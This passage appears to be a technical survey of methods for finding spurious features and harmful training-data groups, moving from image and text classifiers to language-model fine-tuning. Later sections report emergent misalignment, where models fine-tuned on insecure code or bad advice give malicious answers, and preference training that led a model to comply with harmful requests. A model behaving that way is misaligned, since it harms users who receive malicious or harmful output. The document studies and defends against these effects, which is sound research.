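Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) share one of their two highlighted positions and score 0.25/0.375 = 0.67.

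The second map can also be an outline of the object. On Waterbirds, Serianni and colleagues compared the network's attention with the outline of the bird as they increased the share of birds on their usual background from 50% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap fell from 0.72 to 0.42. These are relative declines of 74% and 42%, which contradicts their statement that the two match almost exactly in proportion. The overlap did fall along with accuracy here, but across 17 CelebA attributes it had no strong relationship with worst-group accuracy, so it can't replace that measure.

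Blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with gender in the network's predictions. Serianni and colleagues weakened or strengthened each attribute's correlation with gender in the training set, then compared the attention map for the attribute with the map for gender. Their main finding was that the overlap rose and fell with the correlation for wavy hair but hardly changed for blond hair.

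They conclude that some unlabelled feature may connect blond hair and gender, so rebalancing by gender might work poorly. Earlier researchers had suggested hair length and the amount of visible hair as hidden biases in CelebA. If one of these is the cause, groups based on gender only approximately match the network's behaviour.

A simpler explanation may be that the score compares locations, so it can't distinguish two features in the same place. Serianni and colleagues found this with eyeglasses, whose maps overlapped strongly with those for gender although glasses and gender are only weakly correlated. When they trained a gender classifier only on people wearing glasses, its attention moved to the mouth, which suggests that the original overlap came from separate features around the eyes. Blond hair might overlap with gender cues in the same way, regardless of the training data.

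Rebalancing by gender also does well on the usual measure, worst-group accuracy. But those groups are defined by gender, so the measure wouldn't show whether the model still relies on hair length. To test that directly, one could label hair length in a few hundred test images and compare accuracy on blond people with short and long hair, separately for men and women.

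## Applying the procedure to text classifiers and language models

Some assumptions behind the image methods don't hold for text. A program can compare two images' relevance maps position by position because images can be resized to the same dimensions. But film reviews range from one sentence to several pages, and a giveaway such as "3/10" can appear anywhere in them. The spurious feature may also be a topic or writing style, which, like the bluish tint in the skin-lesion photographs, has no specific location. Text is easier to work with in some ways, because a short program can check whether it contains a word, and a person or a language model can rewrite a sentence without leaving a blank area.

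Most of the classifiers below are BERT or RoBERTa models, which are transformers pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Clustering word importance

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, solve the length problem by giving every text one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary:

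1. Score how important each token in the text was to the prediction. They use the size of the gradient at that token.
2. Write each score into the token's vocabulary entry. If a token occurs several times, keep its highest score. Tokens that don't occur get zero.
3. Keep the five largest entries, set the others to zero and scale the vector to length 1.
4. Run k-means on the vectors.

Suppose the five entries for one review are 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "/", 0.5 for "10", 0.2 for "boring" and 0.1 for "plot". A much longer review has 0.5 for "3", 0.4 for "/", 0.5 for "10", 0.3 for "awful" and 0.1 for "acting". After scaling, their similarity is 0.89, regardless of where the rating appears in either review. If a third review shared only "boring" with the first among its top five tokens, the similarity between those two would be close to zero.

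Ebert and colleagues applied the procedure to IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They took 2,500 test reviews that a BERT classifier had predicted to be negative and grouped them into five clusters. In one cluster, the most important tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Of the reviews in this cluster, 98% contained a numerical rating such as "4/10", so the classifier could predict the label from the rating alone. The cluster held half of the 245 reviews in the sample that contained such a rating.

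They also clustered the classifier's last-layer activations at the marker token that opens every input, where BERT gathers information for its prediction. In the best cluster, only 12% of reviews contained ratings, compared with 9.8% in the whole sample. Activations had worked as well as importance scores in an earlier trial where planted code words determined the label, but that success didn't carry over to this natural feature.

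The importance cluster missed some reviews that contain ratings, and most of these had at most one digit among their five top-scoring tokens. If the scores are right, the classifier relied less on the rating in those reviews, so the cluster tracks reliance better than a search for digits would. But another scoring method, integrated gradients, did poorly on the same test, so some of the misses may come from errors in the scores.

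For a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, a plot of the same vectors showed a tight group of software-generated, non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:" and a title. These comments made up more than 1% of the test set, where they can only inflate accuracy.

Ebert and colleagues then tested the importance scores by inserting the ten tokens with the highest average importance in toxic comments, one at a time, into 10,000 non-toxic comments. The predicted probability of toxicity rose by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 31 points for words chosen by their statistical association with the toxic label. This confirms that the classifier is sensitive to these words, but some insults do make a comment toxic, so someone still has to decide which words are spurious.

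The vectors discard word order, position and length. A classifier that had learned to call long reviews negative would leave no trace in them.

### Rare labels within a cluster

Activations worked better for Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, who wanted to find counterexamples to shortcuts without naming the shortcuts. One of their datasets is MultiNLI, which consists of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Their method resembles the way Le and colleagues looked for blond men in clusters of mostly dark-haired ones:

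1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on the dataset and save its activations at the opening marker token.
2. Cluster the activations, and train a fresh copy of the pretrained model to predict each example's cluster.
3. Cluster the new model's activations into ten groups.
4. Find the most common label in each group. Treat examples with any other label as counterexamples.
5. Assign each test example to the group of its nearest training example, and label it a counterexample by the same rule.

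Reif and Schwartz include the second step because ordinary clustering mostly grouped examples by label, which leaves few counterexamples to find. On two datasets, the fourth step would have marked over 40% of the training examples, so for those they marked only the examples with the rarest label in each group.

To see how much the counterexamples mattered, the researchers removed them from the training set and trained a larger RoBERTa on the rest. The table gives the model's accuracy on the counterexamples in the test set. QQP contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates, and WANLI and ANLI are harder versions of the MultiNLI task.

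| Dataset | Share of training set removed | All training data | Random examples removed | Counterexamples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 21% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 50.5% |
| QQP | 18% | 73.5% | 71.8% | 31.3% |
| WANLI | 13% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 25.8% |
| ANLI | 18% | 44.3% | 44.2% | 12.3% |

Part of this drop follows from the construction. Removing the counterexamples leaves each group with no training examples that have the labels of its test counterexamples, so a model that learns which labels go with each group will get every test counterexample wrong. This can happen even if the groups don't correspond to a spurious feature, and a mislabelled example would also count as a counterexample.

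The results on HANS are better evidence. HANS is a hand-built test in which the two sentences share most of their words, so a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment" even when the second doesn't follow from the first. On pairs where it doesn't follow, accuracy was 56.5% after training on all of MultiNLI, 55.7% after removing random examples and 2.9% after removing the counterexamples. The clusters had evidently picked out many of the examples that train a model not to rely on shared words, although the algorithm had no information about word overlap.

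Putting back a fifth of the counterexamples closed about half of the accuracy gap, and adding more helped much less. As with images, reweighting can't make up for missing counterexamples. When the training set had none, neither of two standard corrections raised accuracy on MultiNLI or QQP counterexamples by more than 2 points. One correction gives less weight to examples that are easy for a biased model, and the other trains only on examples about which the model's confidence varies.

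### Which of two confounded features a classifier learns

In the extreme case, the training set has no counterexamples. If every text in one class is Spanish code and every text in the other is English prose, language and code predict the label equally well, and two of the four possible groups are missing. When researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on such data in 2026 and tested it on the missing groups, Spanish prose and English code, it classified the texts by language.

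They repeated the experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, and found that a single number per feature, its strength $s$, predicts most of the outcomes:

$$d(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

$d(A,B)$ is how strongly the classifier favours feature $A$ over feature $B$ on the two unseen combinations, measured in log-odds. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the difference of 5 would correspond to a probability of about 99% for the class that language indicates. When the researchers left out one pair at a time, they correctly predicted from the other pairs which feature the classifier favoured for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuned models and 96.5% with linear classifiers fitted to the activations.

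Features present throughout a text, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies is therefore likely to learn a different feature if one correlates with lying in its training data.

Where the activations were read also mattered in these experiments. How far a feature shifted the average activations over a passage largely determined its strength for the linear classifiers, but predicted it less well for the fine-tuned models, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.85 when the shift was measured at the token where the model is about to answer. A single planted string barely moves the average over a passage, yet the fine-tuned models often relied on it. In such cases, clustering the averaged activations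 would group examples by topic or language, even though the classifier used the string.

When the instructions that came with each text specified which feature to use, the fine-tuned models usually relied on that feature more, but the linear classifiers hardly changed. Counterexamples helped both, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data.

### Writing shortcuts as programs

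A cluster of texts still needs someone to work out what its members share. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from the other end, with a language model that proposes possible shortcuts and writes each as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. The groups therefore come from the text itself, and the classifier's behaviour enters only when they test the candidates:

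1. Show a language model batches of training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. Check and repair the programs it writes.
2. Run every program on the examples and test whether its result goes with a label. Keep patterns whose association holds up on a second, separate part of the data.
3. Look at examples that have the pattern but not the associated label. Drop the pattern if the classifier doesn't predict that label unusually often there.
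4. Have a language model rewrite texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. Measure how far the probability of the associated label falls. If the average fall is significant and exceeds a set threshold, count the pattern as one the classifier uses.

The second step measures association with an odds ratio. In MultiNLI, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with contradiction. If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it would be. The odds ratio describes the data, and the later steps test whether a given model uses the association, much like the experiments that pasted patches into images.

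For MultiNLI, the procedure produced ten patterns, including several kinds of word overlap and negation in the second sentence. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the pattern in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although its odds ratio was 10.01. A strong correlation in the data evidently does not reliably show what a particular model has learned.

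On film reviews, the test found no shortcuts among the 13 word patterns that occurred often enough to check. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because words such as "dull" express the sentiment the classifier should detect. The rewriting step may explain the result more directly. An edit that removes "dull" but keeps the review negative must express the criticism in other words, and a classifier that also responds to those words will give the same answer. The test therefore measures reliance on particular wording when the meaning stays the same.

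They then used the patterns as group labels for CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not and annotated for eight demographic identities. Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, and together these six covered six of the eight identities. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 combinations of identity and label. The table shows BERT's results after its last layer is refitted on groups from different sources.

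| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| The same words after statistical checks | 68.2% |
| Patterns from a language model, no checks | 65.1% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, starting from a different trained network. The intervention test added little here. Refitting with all ten patterns gave 70.7%, and leaving out the one that failed the strictest version of the test gave 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage also depends on the correction method, since the ten patterns did worse than simple word lists when the classifier was trained alongside a deliberately biased one.

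On MultiNLI, refitting the last layer didn't help. A variant of the two-model method worked best, raising BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their correct label. When several patterns occurred in one text, the edits removed them together, which can overstate the effect of each. The larger limitation is that a one-line program can't detect a topic or a style.

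### Grouping by style with sparse autoencoders

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can group texts by style using a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and learns to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as apologies or mentions of dogs. Another language model names each entry based on texts that activate it.

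Jiang and colleagues run the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on each text and keep the highest value of each entry over all tokens. This gives a vector of 65,536 entries regardless of the text's length. Of these entries, 61,521 have names, so anyone who wants to cluster texts by tone or reasoning style can delete the entries whose names are unrelated to that property.

They tried this on 1,000 worked solutions to school maths problems. Clustering ordinary text embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. When they kept only the 500 entries closest in meaning to "step by step reasoning", the clusters grouped solutions by how they were written. One cluster contained solutions organised by "First" and "Then", and another contained solutions that used connectives such as "so" and "since". These clusters were less distinct than most of the subject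 clusters. A language model given only the cluster descriptions assigned between 55% and 75% of the solutions to the correct cluster.

These groups show what the data contains, not what the model under investigation relies on, because a different model processes the texts. Jiang and colleagues tested reliance separately in their study of Tulu-3, a language model whose fine-tuning data is public. They searched 10,000 of its training examples for entries that occur together and found that mathematical prompts went with the word "hope" in the answers. Many answers ended with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

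They then wrote new prompts with and without the features that seemed to trigger the phrase. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, particularly when a problem had several parts and included a character. These two features sometimes triggered it in programming questions too. A comparable model from the same family without this training never used the phrase.

### Scoring fine-tuning data with trait directions

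A language model that writes free text has no classes to form groups with. The usual concern is that some of the fine-tuning data teaches an unwanted trait. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

If someone has a concept direction for the trait, which this literature calls a persona vector, they can score every training example along it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare three ways of doing so. The simplest, the vector filter, projects the activations for prompt $x$ and training answer $y$ onto the trait direction $v$:

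$$I_{\text{filter}} = v^\top a(x, y)$$

The projection difference subtracts the score of the answer $y'$ that the model would have given before fine-tuning:

$$I_{\text{diff}} = v^\top \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right]$$

Suppose one training answer scores 2.1 and the model's own answer scores 2.0, while another training answer scores 1.5 and the model's own answer scores 0.2. The filter ranks the first example higher, but training on it would change little because the model already answers that way. Ranking by the difference between the two scores, which is 0.1 for the first example and 1.3 for the second, reverses the order.

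The third score, concept influence, uses gradients to estimate how much training on an example would increase the trait. For 1,000 examples, the filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and concept influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding some compute-intensive preparation for concept influence.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or maths mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were. Filtering by any of the three scores could lower the rating, and concept influence was the most reliable. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which look nothing like the evil answers used to define the direction. Training on only the top 10% to 20%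 of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture, so a small group of examples can account for most of the effect.

The filter did best on a real collection of conversations. According to *Concept Influence*, fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that scored as safest made the model as capable as fine-tuning on all of them, and gave it a substantially lower evil score.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire applied a similar idea to preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. After preference training, the language model OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, when they included a formatting instruction. The researchers averaged the change in activations from the old answers to the new answers to such requests. They then ranked 378,000 training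 pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers aligned with this average change.

In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut them by 78%. Once the direction was known, the ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 to have a language model read all the pairs.

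Goodfire also ran the search without starting from a known fault, and this version most resembles the clustering of images. The researchers computed the same two kinds of difference for random test prompts and random training pairs, then clustered the table of similarities between them. Some clusters corresponded to changes in formatting and to wordier greetings. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had stopped refusing, one with training pairs that rewarded compliance and the other with pairs that rewarded refusal. The researchers don't claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the role of the format instruction.

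### When removing a group changes nothing

These successes involve data with an identifiable harmful part. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove ordinary habits that a later OLMo model shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples using linear classifiers on activations, changes in activations, gradients, and a language model that read each example, then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained.

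For most habits, this filtering worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marking from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold text either. Filtering reliably removed only one habit, refusing harmful requests.

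The scores themselves had some use. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
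| Gradients | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the text | 97% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had most of the habits before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the habits. A group of examples can therefore display a feature accurately without being the reason the model has it, and only retraining without the group can show whether it is.

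### Finding a spurious factor in the gradients

All the trait-direction methods require knowing the trait. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) look for a trait without labels, using gradients instead of activations. Activations describe how the model represents an example, while the gradient describes how training on that example would change the weights. An answer the model would have given anyway can produce strong activations along a trait direction but almost no gradient.

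They use LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to each of many weight matrices. That correction is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients $g_i$ of all the examples:

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \alpha_i A_S + g_i^T$$

The term $\alpha_i A_S$ is the push towards the spurious factor, for example a malicious persona behind all the insecure code, and $g_i^T$ is everything else. The method depends on three assumptions:

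- The factor is coherent. It pushes the weights in the same direction $A_S$ in every example, and only the strength $\alpha_i$ varies.
- The task is complex, so its gradients are spread over many directions.
- The factor is surprising. The pretrained model doesn't expect it to accompany the task, so its push is much larger than the task's average push.

Suppose 100 examples each push with strength 1 towards the persona and with strength 1 towards one of ten programming topics, and all these directions are at right angles. The pushes add up to 100 towards the persona and 10 towards each topic. The persona is then the largest component of $\Delta W$, and a standard decomposition returns this component as a pair of vectors $u$ and $v$.

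A theorem in the paper bounds the error. Ignoring noise from the limited number of examples, the match between the recovered and true directions, where 1 is perfect, is at least

$$1 - \frac{2\,\lVert \mu_T \rVert}{\bar{\alpha}_S \sqrt{r_T}}$$

where $\lVert \mu_T \rVert$ is the size of the task's average push, $\bar{\alpha}_S$ that of the factor's, and $r_T$ the number of directions the task is spread over. If the factor's push is five times the task's and the task covers 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9. If the two pushes are equal and the task covers four directions, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

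The full method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Decompose each $\Delta W$ and save its largest pair of vectors, $u$ and $v$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again. At every training step, subtract the part of the gradient that lies along $uv^\top$.

This leaves whatever the pretrained model already had along that direction and stops fine-tuning from adding to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on either bad medical advice or a set of financial Reddit posts that was 70% right-leaning. They measured the unwanted effect as the share of misaligned answers to general questions for the insecure code and medical advice, and as the average probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics for the Reddit posts.

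| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The task scores for code and medicine measure how well the model learned to produce the flawed material. On insecure code, a direction found with labelled answers worked at first, but misalignment returned to 3.3% in a longer run, whereas it stayed at zero with GRASP.

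The medical result rests on few answers, about 22 of 800 (2.7%) versus about 4 of 800 (0.5%). In the political experiment, the pretrained model had a 33.6% probability of giving a right-leaning answer, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. But the pretrained model scored 1.69 on financial content, so both versions of the training made its advice worse.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly meet their assumptions. In other data, the largest component might be what the fine-tuning is meant to teach, such as a polite tone for customer service. They advise inspecting this direction before removing it.

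GRASP finds a direction but doesn't sort the training examples. Projecting each example's gradient onto $uv^\top$ would rank the examples by how strongly they push the model towards the factor, and someone could then read, remove or rewrite the top-ranked group. The paper doesn't test this. It might not help much with a persona that runs through every example, because there would be no clean examples at the bottom of the ranking.
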